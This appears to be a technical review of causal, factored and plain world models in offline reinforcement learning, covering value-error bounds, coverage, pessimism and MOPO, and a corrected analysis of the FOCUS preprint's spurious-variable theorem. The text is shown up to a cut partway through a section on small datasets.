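# Causal and factored world models in offline reinforcement learning: what the error bounds and experiments show

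## What makes a world model causal, factored or plain?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. A program chooses actions, receives rewards, and learns, usually by trial and error, to collect more reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no further contact with the environment. This setting suits fields such as health care and robotics, where random experiments are expensive or dangerous.

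Many offline methods first learn a world model, a predictor of what the environment will do next, and then use it to search for a good policy. The term has broadened, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses from robot control to video generation. It also records the narrow sense common in reinforcement learning: a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, paired with a predictor of reward. The error bounds in this field concern the narrow kind. Plain, factored and causal world models all make these predictions but differ in which inputs each part of the predictor may use.

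### The decision process and the dataset

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the policy π picks an action a, a reward r(s, a) follows, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

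Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, describe the offline setting. The dataset holds n records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The states and actions follow a distribution ρ, which reflects the policy that collected the data, and the true transition P generates the next states. The learner controls neither ρ nor P. It fits a world model to the records and then tests candidate policies in the model, including policies that combine actions in ways the data-collecting policy never did.

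### Wipers and brakes

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the causal method FOCUS, gives the example of a car whose speed depends on the gas and brake pedals but not on the wipers. On rainy days, however, the car tends to slow down when the wipers are running. A plain world model trained on rainy-day data therefore wrongly predicts that switching on the wipers slows the car, even in dry weather.

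Suppose the state in the example has three variables (speed, rain and how wet the windscreen is) and the action has three more (gas, brake and wiper switch). The next speed depends on the current speed, gas and brake; this toy version ignores that rain makes roads slippery. The next wetness depends on the current wetness, the rain and the wiper switch, and the next rain depends only on the current rain. A diagram of these dependencies has the six current variables on the left, the three next-state variables on the right, and seven arrows, one for each direct influence. The parents of a next-state variable are the variables with arrows into it.

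A plain world model draws all eighteen possible arrows. Some authors call it a "dense" model for that reason. A factored world model has a separate predictor for each next-state variable, and each predictor reads only some of the inputs. In the notation of Uehara and Sun, the factored transition is

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(s′[i] | s[paᵢ], a),

where s′[i] is the i-th next-state variable and paᵢ lists its parents in the current state. The probability of the whole next state is a product of small probabilities, one per variable. The idea is old: *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) traces it to work by Boutilier and colleagues in 1995, whose purpose was to write down very large decision processes compactly.

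In the formula, each factor takes only its own state parents but the whole action as input, which matters for the wipers. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) splits the action into variables as well, so that a predictor can leave out the parts of the action that don't affect its target. The table shows the inputs each version would use.

| Next-state variable | Plain model | Factored, whole action | Factored, parents only |
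|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | all six inputs | speed; gas, brake, wiper switch | speed; gas, brake |
| Windscreen wetness | all six inputs | wetness, rain; gas, brake, wiper switch | wetness, rain; wiper switch |
| Rain | all six inputs | rain; gas, brake, wiper switch | rain |

In the third column, the wiper switch is still an input to the speed predictor, so a model of that form can still make the wiper mistake, even though it omits some irrelevant state variables. Only the form in the last column rules out that mistake.

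A spurious variable is an input that is correlated with a parent of the target in the dataset but is not itself a parent. The wiper switch is spurious for speed, because drivers both brake and turn on the wipers when it rains, but it is a parent of the windscreen's wetness. Whether an input is spurious therefore depends on the target, and deleting the wipers from the data would damage the model's predictions of wetness. The correlation between wiping and braking comes from the driver's behaviour rather than the car's mechanics. *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the FOCUS paper, likewise traces spurious relations to the preferences of the policy that generated the data.

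The 2022 preprint defines spurious variables more strictly, as variables that are independent of the causal ones in the true data distribution and become strongly related to them only in a biased sample. This definition makes proofs easier, but it is an idealisation. In a decision process, every distribution over states and actions comes from some policy, so there is no neutral "true" distribution of pedal and wiper use. The closest equivalent is a dataset in which someone has deliberately varied the inputs independently of one another.

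### Predicting well and being right about actions

In the factored formula, once the parents are known, the other inputs add nothing to the prediction. In a causal world model, each predictor must also stay correct when somebody sets an input by choice, whatever policy they use to choose it. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

Suppose that the true rule for speed is

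next speed = speed + 2 × gas − 3 × brake,

with brake and wiper switch each either 0 or 1, and suppose that the rainy-day driver always uses the two together. In every record, then, brake equals wiper. Consider a factored model that has picked the wrong third input:

next speed = speed + 2 × gas − 3 × wiper.

This model is as sparse as the true one and fits every record exactly. But if the driver switches on the wipers without braking, it predicts a loss of 3 units of speed, when the real loss is zero. If the driver brakes with the wipers off, it predicts no loss, when the real loss is 3. A plain model that reads both inputs could split the weight, at −1.5 each. It would also fit the records perfectly, but its prediction would be off by 1.5 units whenever the driver took only one of the two actions. Nothing in this dataset favours the true rule over either of these models.

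Zhu and colleagues give a purer example. A rooster's crowing predicts sunrise, and as long as the rooster never crows on a morning without sun, the prediction error is zero. A planner that used this model to make the day sunny would force the rooster to crow, which would have no effect on the sun. More recent work states the requirement formally. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, observe that accurate prediction does not in general recover the mechanisms behind the data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, also from 2026, holds that a true causal world model must be identifiable at the level of interventions, meaning that the data and assumptions together must determine what an action would do.

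### When the two readings coincide

Sparsity alone does not make a factored model causal, as the wiper model shows. Some conditions on the environment and the log do.

The log has to contain the whole state. If it recorded neither the rain nor the brake pedal, the wiper switch would help predict the next speed however much data was collected, because it is correlated with the missing variables, and any method that looks for useful inputs would keep it. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a paper on finding causes in time series, gives this as the reason for assuming that there are no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the logged action or state and what follows it. A lemma in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) states that an outcome has the same probability whether the action was observed or imposed, provided that the variables one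 conditions on include every direct cause of the action.

Causes also have to come before effects, so the arrows run only from left to right, and a dependence between the current brake and the next speed can be read in only one direction. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) uses this assumption to limit the candidate parents of the next state to the current state and action. Time order isn't enough to establish causation, because one event can regularly precede another without causing it, as a rooster's crow precedes sunrise.

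Finally, variables within one time step must not influence each other. If the log has one entry per minute, rain can start and wet the windscreen between two entries. Knowing that it is raining now then helps predict whether the windscreen is wet now, even given everything in the previous entry, so the product formula fails. Redundant measurements cause a similar problem. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) mention a robot arm whose state lists both its joint angles and the position of its tip, which the angles determine. They add that transitions may not be independent for rich observations such as images, where a model may first need to learn a more compact set of variables.

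Under these conditions, plus one more called faithfulness, an input is a parent of a next-state variable if and only if the two remain dependent once all the other current inputs are held fixed. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both prove versions of this rule, which links prediction to causation, and *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) restates it. In rough outline, a dependence that survives comes from either a direct arrow or a common cause further back. Holding the other inputs fixed blocks any common cause that acts through the recorded state, and an unrecorded one would contradict the assumption that the state is complete, so the dependence must come from a direct arrow.

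Faithfulness means that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than a coincidence. The rainy-day log violates it. Brake and wiper are always equal in that log, so when the wiper setting is held fixed, the brake never varies and adds no information. The rule would therefore discard the brake, which is a real cause, and by the same reasoning it would discard the wiper. The log can reveal the parents only if it includes some records in which the driver brakes without wiping or wipes without braking.

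### Two kinds of shift

"Generalisation" in this literature covers two different situations, and a result about one may say little about the other.

In the first case, the policy changes but the environment stays the same. For example, a new driver takes over the same car on the same roads and brakes in dry weather. The transition P(s′ | s, a) is unchanged, and only the mix of states and actions is new. Yu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose controller holds its velocity near 1. Its position then increases at nearly the same rate as time, so a plain model may learn to predict position from time. That prediction fails when the controller drives at another speed, even though the laws of motion haven't changed. A model restricted to the causal parents of position doesn't use time as an input.

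A plain model can still be accurate under a new policy. When the log contains the whole state, the true P(s′ | s, a) is the same for every policy, so a plain model that learned it correctly for every state and action would be as safe as a causal one. The risk comes from fitting a flexible model to data in which some combinations of inputs rarely occur.

The second kind of shift alters the environment. For example, the car moves to a desert, where rain follows different rules, or its brake pads wear down. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* addresses this kind of shift by looking for predictors that hold across a family of environments. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, includes a test of it in which some features track the best action during training and become pure noise afterwards, though in that test the policy learns the shortcut, not a world model. Causal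 structure helps with this kind of shift only if we also assume that the change doesn't affect the mechanism being predicted. Moving to the desert changes how rain behaves but not how the car's speed responds to its causes, so the speed predictor still works. Worn brake pads change the speed mechanism directly, so even a model with all the correct causal parents of speed will overstate how fast the car slows.

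The theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Uehara and Sun assume that the true transition stays the same while the policy or the distribution of inputs varies. They therefore don't cover changes in the transition itself, such as those caused by worn brakes.

### Two errors

The models can be compared on two quantities. The first is the error in predicting the next state. Zhu and colleagues measure it one variable at a time, as the expected absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. Uehara and Sun compare whole distributions by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. If a model gives the car a 90 per cent chance of slowing down and the true chance is 20 per cent, the distance is 0.7. Both measures are averaged over states and actions, and how these are weighted can determine the result.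 For example, the wiper model above has zero error on the rainy-day log but an error of 3 units at every step where a driver wipes without braking.

The second quantity is the error in a policy's estimated value, which is the absolute difference between the policy's value in the world model and its value in the real environment. This is closer to what a user of the policy cares about, and it can be large when the first error is small, or small when the first is large. Suppose the car is moving at speed 3 and earns a reward of 1 if it is at rest one step later. A policy that only switches on the wipers scores 1 in the wiper model and 0 on the road (ignoring discounting), so the estimated value is wrong by the full reward even though the model fits its dataset perfectly. Conversely, a model could be badly wrong about the windscreen and still give the correct value for any policy that ignores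 the windscreen, since the reward depends only on speed. How much the first error affects the second depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions the policy would visit. Many offline methods also add pessimism, scoring a policy low wherever the data leave the model uncertain.

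## How do prediction errors become errors in a policy's value?

As a policy runs, a world model's small errors at each step can build up into a large error in the policy's predicted total reward. The usual way to bound this error is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The lemma uses the model's one-step prediction error to give an upper bound on the error in the policy's value.

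### The simulation lemma

Suppose the learner knows the reward function and every reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value then lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be its value from state s in the real environment, with transition P, and let V̂(s) be its value from s in the world model, with transition P̂.

The immediate rewards are the same in both and cancel, so only the discounted futures differ:

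V̂(s) − V(s) = γ ( E_P̂[V̂(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)] ).

Here E_P̂ averages over next states drawn from the model, and E_P over next states drawn from the real environment. Adding and subtracting E_P[V̂(s′)] gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ ( E_P̂[V̂(s′)] − E_P[V̂(s′)] ) + γ E_P[ V̂(s′) − V(s′) ].

The term in round brackets is the error in value caused by a single wrong prediction. The remaining term is the original difference one step later, at a state the real environment produced. Repeating the split turns the difference into a discounted sum of these one-step errors along the path the policy follows in the real environment.

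Each of these costs is small if the two next-state distributions are close. Shifting a fraction of the probability from some states to others changes the average of V̂ by at most that fraction times the range of V̂, so the cost of one step is at most the total variation distance divided by 1−γ. The discounts γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1−γ). Let ε be the average total variation distance over the states and actions that π visits, with later steps weighted less in line with the discount. Then

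|V̂ − V| ≤ γε / (1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how many steps matter, and the other reflects how much future value a single wrong step can misplace. (The version in Uehara and Sun leaves out the γ on top, which makes it very slightly weaker.)

With an average error of one per cent (ε = 0.01), the bound is 3.8 out of a possible 20 at γ = 0.95 and 99 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. In the second case, the bound rules out almost nothing.

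This picture is pessimistic partly because of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the classic argument adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. If the error is at most ε in every state, the real and predicted state distributions overlap by at least (1−ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound, 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)), gives 3.2 and 49.7 in the two cases above, and they construct a two-state example in which the error equals the bound.

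But their improvement needs the error to be small everywhere, and a learner can usually hope only for a small average error. Swapping the model and reality in their example shows that the error in value can be large even when the average prediction error is small. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it breaks. The model predicts that it will run forever, but the real machine always breaks after the first step. At γ = 0.99, the model's value is 100 and the real value is 1. The model is wrong about only one transition, and the first step carries one per cent of the discounted weight, so ε is 0.01. The error in value is 99, which equals the simulation lemma's bound.

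### The visits that count

The average in ε is over the visits that π makes in the real environment. A symmetric derivation averages over the visits that π makes in the model instead. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) uses this second form because an algorithm can simulate its own model as often as it likes. Both forms require a small error under the policy being evaluated, whereas fitting a model to a dataset controls the error under the policy that collected the data.

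The same model can have a much larger average error under a new policy than on the dataset. Suppose the driver wipes without braking in 1 per cent of the logged records, while a new policy does so in 40 per cent of its visits. If the model has a total variation error of 0.1 in those situations and none elsewhere, its average error is 0.001 on the dataset but 0.04 under the new policy. At γ = 0.95, this raises the bound on the value error from 0.38 to 15.2, out of a possible 20.

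The concentrability coefficient puts a price on this change of policy. In its simplest form it is

C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / ρ(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the share of the new policy's discounted visits that fall on state s and action a, and ρ(s, a) is the share of the dataset that does. In the example C is 40. No state and action counts for more than C times its weight in the dataset, so the average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error on the dataset. If the new policy ever does something that the dataset never shows, C is infinite and the bound is empty. That is the situation in the original rainy-day log, where nobody wipes without braking.

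C is a worst-case measure of coverage, and other measures are less strict. Uehara and Sun divide each candidate model's squared prediction error under the new policy by its squared error on the dataset, and take the largest ratio. This coefficient never exceeds C, and it can be much smaller because sparse data in a region does no harm if all the candidate models are accurate there. For a factored model, one can also measure coverage factor by factor. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Karabag and Topcu, 2023) lets the required accuracy for each state-action pair depend on how often the new policy uses it, so estimates for rarely used pairs can be poor. The result also holds for data from continuous runs, in which each sample depends on the previous one.

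### Adding up the errors of the factors

The simulation lemma concerns the error in the whole next state, and a simple inequality links that error to those of a factored model's separate predictors. If the true transition and the model both have the product form, then for any given state and action

TV(whole next state) ≤ TV(variable 1) + TV(variable 2) + … + TV(variable d).

To see why, suppose we draw each next-state variable twice, once from its true distribution and once from the model's. If the two distributions for a variable are at distance δ, the draws can be linked so that they differ with probability δ. The two complete next states differ only if at least one variable differs, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the δs. For the car, errors of 0.02 for speed, 0.03 for wetness and 0.01 for rain give at most 0.06 for the whole state. The inequality still holds after averaging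 over visits, so the sum of the average factor errors can replace ε in the simulation lemma.

The inequality also holds for a plain model that uses every input, as long as that model predicts the next-state variables independently of one another given those inputs. Any advantage of a factored model therefore has to come from smaller errors in its individual predictors.

With many variables, the sum of the per-variable errors can greatly overstate the distance between the whole distributions. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives two examples, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and an error of 0.01 per variable, so that the sum is 1. If "yes" has a true probability of 0 and a predicted probability of 0.01 for every variable, the distance is 0.63, and the sum is a fair guide. If the probabilities are instead 0.495 and 0.505, the distance is at most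 0.1, because a single draw of all 100 variables is too noisy to give much evidence of which distribution it came from. Kontorovich also proves that the distance is never much below the square root of the summed squares of the errors, so for d variables the sum overstates it by at most a factor of √d, up to a constant.

When all the yes-or-no variables are alike, a formula in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum has the right size while the expected number of events across all the variables is around one or lower, and becomes increasingly loose above that. *TV over Bernoulli products* (2026) proves that the sum is at most four times the true distance when every probability is at most 1/d². Adding up a world model's errors would therefore loosen the bound only a little for a machine with many rarely triggered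 alarms, but could loosen it a lot for one with many noisy readings.

The bound is even looser for policy evaluation, because the sum also includes errors in variables that don't affect the reward, such as the windscreen's wetness.

### Pessimism

So far the policy has been fixed. Planning makes matters worse because a planner searches for the policy with the highest value in the model, and that value may be high because the model is wrong. Let π* be a comparator policy, the one a guarantee compares the learned policy with, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest value in the model. The loss from using π̂ instead of π* is at most the sum of the two policies' evaluation errors, as Lobel and Parr show for the case where π* is optimal. The dataset may cover π* well, but it may not cover π̂ well, because π̂ was chosen only for its value in the model.

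Pessimism removes the evaluation error of π̂ from the bound. Suppose the learner has a low estimate L(π) that never exceeds the true value V(π), and picks the π̂ with the highest L. Uehara and Sun's argument then takes one line:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

The left-hand inequality holds because L(π̂) is no higher than V(π̂). The right-hand inequality holds because π̂ has the highest low estimate, so L(π̂) is at least L(π*). The resulting bound is the gap between the true value of the comparator π* and its low estimate.

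For example, suppose a careful policy has a true value of 12, an ordinary estimate of 12 and a low estimate of 10, while a reckless policy has a true value of 5, an ordinary estimate of 15 and a low estimate of 4. Ordinary planning picks the reckless policy and loses 7. Pessimistic planning picks the careful one, and the inequality guarantees a loss of at most 2.

To get their low estimates, Uehara and Sun fit the most likely model and keep every candidate that stays close to it on the dataset. They then score each policy by its worst value among the models they have kept. If the true transition is among the candidates, the loss relative to π* is, with high probability, at most a constant times

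(1−γ)⁻² × √( C* × log(number of candidate models) / n ),

where C* is their coverage coefficient for π* and n is the number of records. (The full formula also has a term for the chosen level of confidence inside the logarithm.) Four times the data halves the bound, and four times the coefficient doubles it. The dataset has to cover only the comparator, whereas earlier guarantees for methods that assumed no more about the models required it to cover every policy.

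On the rainy-day log, this method prevents the wiper mistake even with a plain model. The brake rule and the wiper rule both fit that log, so the method keeps both. It scores a policy that only wipes by the brake rule, under which wiping achieves nothing. But it also scores a policy that only brakes by the wiper rule, so it undervalues a policy that works. Pessimism therefore prevents the more harmful error, overvaluing wiping, but knowing the true causes would also let the planner value braking correctly.

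### MOPO's penalty

Searching over all policies and all surviving models is too slow for most real problems, as Uehara and Sun acknowledge. MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, builds the pessimism into the reward instead. It trains the policy inside a single learned model with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u(s, a) measures how uncertain the model is and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

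The simulation lemma explains why this can work. If u(s, a) is always at least the model's total variation error, and λ = γ/(1−γ), then the penalties along a policy's path add up to at least the possible overestimate of its value, so the penalised value is a low estimate in the sense above. Yu, Thomas and colleagues prove that the learned policy's true value is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty along π's path in the model. The factor of 2 appears because the model's estimate of π's value may already be too low, and the penalty lowers it further.

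Taken literally, the theory sets λ to 99 at γ = 0.99, so an uncertainty of just 0.01 cancels a reward of 0.99. Total variation is also a harsh measure for continuous states. If the real dynamics and the model are both deterministic, predicting a speed of 3.01 when the actual speed is 3.00 counts as the maximum error of 1. The MOPO paper offers an alternative based on the distance between predicted and actual next states, but it requires the value to change smoothly with the state, which generally can't be checked.

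In practice, MOPO trains several neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a spread for the next state, and sets u to the largest spread that any of them predicts. The user tunes λ. Yu, Thomas and colleagues say that this estimate of the error has no theoretical guarantee. On 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated robot movement, MOPO still had a higher average score than the same kind of method without the penalty, though the scores often varied widely between runs. In a task where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle that wasn't rewarded in its training data, MOPO scored about 2,531 and the unpenalised method about 14.

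MOPO's networks read every input, so it is a natural plain baseline for causal methods, and it is still used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives MOPO's penalty as the generic form of pessimism for learned models, usually with the disagreement between the networks as u. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) keeps MOPO fixed to compare world models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it for real robots. MOPO's weakness here is that networks trained on the same log may all learn the same shortcut, so their predictions about a driver who wipes without braking will not necessarily be uncertain or disagree.

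### Good values from a poor model

The simulation lemma works in one direction only: as with the windscreen, a large prediction error need not mean a large error in value.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out how wide the gap can be. They consider an environment with S states and a simulator that supplies the same number of sampled transitions from each state. The learner estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then computes the value of a fixed policy as if those estimates were exact. To get the value right to within a tolerance τ from every starting state, it needs a total of roughly

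S / ( (1−γ)³ τ² )

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table of transition probabilities has about S² free entries, so learning it accurately can take S times as many samples.

This is because the error in value depends on (P̂ − P)V, the difference between the average next-state value under the estimated and the true transitions. The learner has to get that average right for only one function, V, rather than get the probability of each next state right. Suppose a state leads to any of 10,000 next states with equal probability, and the learner draws 1,000 samples. It misses at least 9,000 of the next states, so the total variation error is at least 0.9 and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. Yet if the next-state values lie between 0 and 20, the sampled average has a standard error of at most 0.32, because overestimated probabilities for some next states offset underestimated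 ones for others.

This result applies to a simulator that the learner can query in any state, so it doesn't solve the coverage problem of offline data. The errors must also be random to offset each other. In the wiper model, every prediction for a driver who uses the wipers without braking is wrong in the same direction, and more rainy-day records would not change that.

A plain model that predicts the next state less accurately than a causal one may therefore still evaluate a given policy just as well, because a bound on prediction error does not set a minimum for evaluation error. Similarly, when upper bounds on value error are compared, as in the FOCUS policy theorem, the model with the larger bound does not necessarily have the larger error.

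## How much can a spurious variable harm next-state prediction?

A spurious variable makes the estimate of a policy's value less accurate by worsening one of the next-state predictors. In their 2022 preprint on FOCUS, Zhu and colleagues calculate the increase in prediction error for the simplest case, a linear predictor with one causal input and one spurious input. They conclude correctly that the spurious input can raise the error under some conditions, but several steps of their proof are wrong, and correcting them changes when a user should expect harm.

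### Two inputs that move together

Let Y be the speed a car loses in the next time step, X_c how hard the driver brakes, and X_s the speed of the wipers, each measured as a difference from its average. The true rule is

Y = βX_c + noise,

where β is the speed lost per unit of braking. The wipers have no effect on Y, but in the dataset they follow the brake:

X_s = gX_c + residual.

The slope g describes how much the wiper setting changes with the brake setting. The residual has mean zero and variance σ_s², and is uncorrelated with X_c. If σ_s² is small, the brake setting almost determines the wiper setting in the log. The analysis evaluates the model on a different distribution, in which the two inputs vary independently.

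Now take a predictor that puts a weight of λ on the wipers and β − λg on the brake. (This λ has nothing to do with MOPO's penalty.) On the dataset its prediction is

(β − λg)X_c + λX_s = βX_c + λ × residual.

If the residual is always zero, as in the rainy-day log where brake and wiper were always equal, every λ gives the same predictions. According to Lemma 4.1 of the preprint, every λ is optimal on the dataset even when the residual isn't zero.

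Something then has to choose among these solutions. Zhu and colleagues use ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, k times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty favours small weights, and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. If X_c has variance 1 and b_c is its weight, setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

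(1 + k) b_c + gλ = β

g b_c + (g² + σ_s² + k) λ = gβ.

Their solution for the spurious weight is

λ = βg / (1 + g² + σ_s² + k + σ_s²/k).

Zhu and colleagues set k = σ_s²/β², citing a rule that Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970. This turns the formula into their Lemma 4.2:

λ = βg / (β² + g² + 1 + σ_s²(1 + 1/β²)).

Since β² + g² is never less than 2|βg|, it follows that |λ| is at most ½. Theorem 4.4 then bounds the average prediction error:

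E|Ŷ − Y| ≤ X_max |λ| (|g| + 1) + ε_c.

Here Ŷ is the prediction, X_max is the largest absolute value that either input can take, and ε_c is the largest size of the noise in Y. The bound holds because the prediction differs from βX_c by λ(X_s − gX_c), which is at most |λ|(X_max + |g|X_max) if the inputs can take any combination of values. A causal model has λ = 0, so its bound is ε_c.

### A worked case

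Suppose β = g = 1, σ_s² = 0.01 and k = 0.01, which is also the penalty that the preprint's rule would choose. The two equations become

1.01 b_c + λ = 1 and b_c + 1.02 λ = 1.

Subtracting one from the other gives λ = b_c/2. The brake therefore gets a weight of 1/1.51, or about 0.66, and the wipers, which have no effect, get about 0.33, a third of the effect of braking.

This hardly matters on new data from the same rainy-day driver. The prediction is 0.993X_c plus 0.331 times the residual, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the excess error (the root-mean-square error on top of the unavoidable noise) is about 0.034. If the wipers instead vary independently of the brake, with variance 1, the prediction is off by −0.338X_c + 0.331X_s and the excess error rises to about 0.47. A ridge model fitted only on the brake gives it a weight of 1/1.01, and its excess error is about 0.01 in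 both situations.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for other values of k, with everything else unchanged.

| Penalty k | Weight on brake | Weight on wipers | Excess error, data like the log | Excess error, wipers independent | Excess error, brake-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
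| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.034 | 0.47 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.067 | 0.68 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

As the penalty k grows, the weight on the wipers rises to a peak at k = σ_s and then falls, because a very large penalty shrinks every weight. When k is 0.1 or 1, the plain model predicts better than the brake-only model on data like the log. Both models underestimate the effect of braking at these penalties, and in the plain model the wipers make up some of the shortfall. A developer who compared the two models on held-out records from the same driver would therefore choose the plain one.

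### Checking the derivation

The checks in this part are new calculations and don't come from the preprint.

Lemma 4.1 holds only when the two inputs are exactly collinear, meaning that one is a multiple of the other. The prediction above contains the term λ × residual, which adds λ²σ_s² to the average squared error. When σ_s² is above zero, this addition is zero only at λ = 0, so the true rule is the only optimum. The preprint's proof drops the residual from inside the squared error because its mean is zero, but a residual with mean zero still increases the average squared error. In the worked case, choosing λ = 0.33 raises that error by only about 0.001, so the optimum is very flat, and a small penalty or a little noise in a small sample can easily move the solution away from it.

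The ridge solution also falls outside the lemma's family of solutions. With λ = 0.331, the lemma gives a brake weight of 0.669, but ridge regression gives 0.662, because the penalty shrinks the total effect as well as dividing it between the brake and the wipers. The shortfall is k × b_c. As a result, Theorem 4.4 can fail for the model it is meant to describe. Without noise, when the brake is at X_max and the wipers are at −X_max, the theorem's bound is 0.662X_max, but the ridge model's error is 0.669X_max. Adding k|b_c|X_max to the bound fixes this. The correction is tiny here but large when k is large, and a brake-only ridge model needs a similar one.

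The choice of penalty is a more serious problem. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) addresses correlated inputs in chemistry and engineering, where ordinary least squares often gives weights that are far too large or have the wrong sign. It rotates the inputs into uncorrelated directions and shows that the best penalty for each direction is σ²/α², where α is the true weight along that direction and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The preprint replaces σ² with a different quantity, the variance of the spurious residual.

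You can see the mistake by changing the units. Recording the speed loss in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second raises β from 1 to 3.6 but changes nothing about the car or the driver. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty would still give the wipers the same share of the effect. Under the preprint's rule, that share, λ/β, drops from 33 per cent to 7 per cent.

The original rule also makes the penalty shrink as data accumulates. Hoerl and Kennard sum the squared errors over all records, whereas the FOCUS analysis averages them, so Hoerl and Kennard's penalty must be divided by the number of records n to compare the two. In the worked case α² is about ½ in both directions. If the outcome noise has variance 0.25, the equivalent penalty is about 0.5/n. With 50 records the penalty is 0.01 and the wipers get the weight of 0.33 found above, while with 5,000 records it is 0.0001 and they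 get about 0.01. The preprint's penalty doesn't depend on n, so the spurious weight would stay at 0.33 however long the log became.

The same substitution hides how much the correlation matters. Zhu and colleagues point out that λ grows as the two inputs become more closely related. Under their rule, though, it grows only from 0.20 to 0.33 as σ_s² falls from 1 to 0.01. If k stays at 0.01 instead, λ goes from about 0.01 to 0.33, and it reaches 0.495 at σ_s² = 0.0001. The two ridge equations show why:

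λ / b_c = g × k / (σ_s² + k).

The weight on the wipers depends on how large their independent variation, σ_s², is relative to the penalty. If the penalty is much smaller than σ_s², the wipers get almost no weight, and λ tends to zero as the penalty does, provided σ_s² is above zero. If the penalty is much larger, ridge regression weights the two inputs as if they were exactly collinear.

The limit of ½ on |λ| also comes from the unusual penalty. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study the case where the causal inputs determine the spurious one exactly and the penalty is vanishingly small. With one causal input, their formula for the spurious weight reduces to βg/(1 + g²). For β = 2 and g = 1, the weight is 1, twice the supposed limit, while Lemma 4.2 gives ⅓.

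Zhu and colleagues also interpret the theorem as adding the same kind of increment for each additional spurious variable, and they carry this sum into their bound on policy value, Theorem 4.5. But adding variables changes the weights. Suppose β = 1 and the log contains m spurious variables, each an exact copy of the brake signal. With a vanishing penalty, each input gets a weight of 1/(m + 1). If the copies later vary independently with variance 1, the excess error is √(m/(m + 1)). Going from one copy to nine therefore raises the error from 0.71 to 0.95, far less than ninefold.

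In the abstract of their 2025 journal version, Zhu and colleagues still report theoretical results, based on the generalisation bound, that favour causal models, and they still list Hoerl and Kennard in the references. The abstract and reference list don't show whether the proof has changed, so these criticisms apply to the preprint.

### Few records

The argument so far has used exact averages, which would require an infinite log. With a finite log, near-collinearity harms prediction even without a penalty, and this may be a better reason to worry about spurious variables than the one in the preprint.

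Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, gives the wipers an average weight of zero across possible datasets. In any one dataset, the weight varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of about σ/√(nσ_s²), which is 0.71 with noise variance 0.25, σ_s² = 0.01 and 50 records. The brake and wipers differ so rarely in the log that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. The approximate excess errors, again as root-mean-square averages, are as follows.

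| Records and model | Data like the log | Wipers independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50, plain, no penalty | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50, plain, k = 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 50, brake only, no penalty | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5,000, plain, no penalty | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 5,000, brake only, no penalty | 0.007 | 0.007 |

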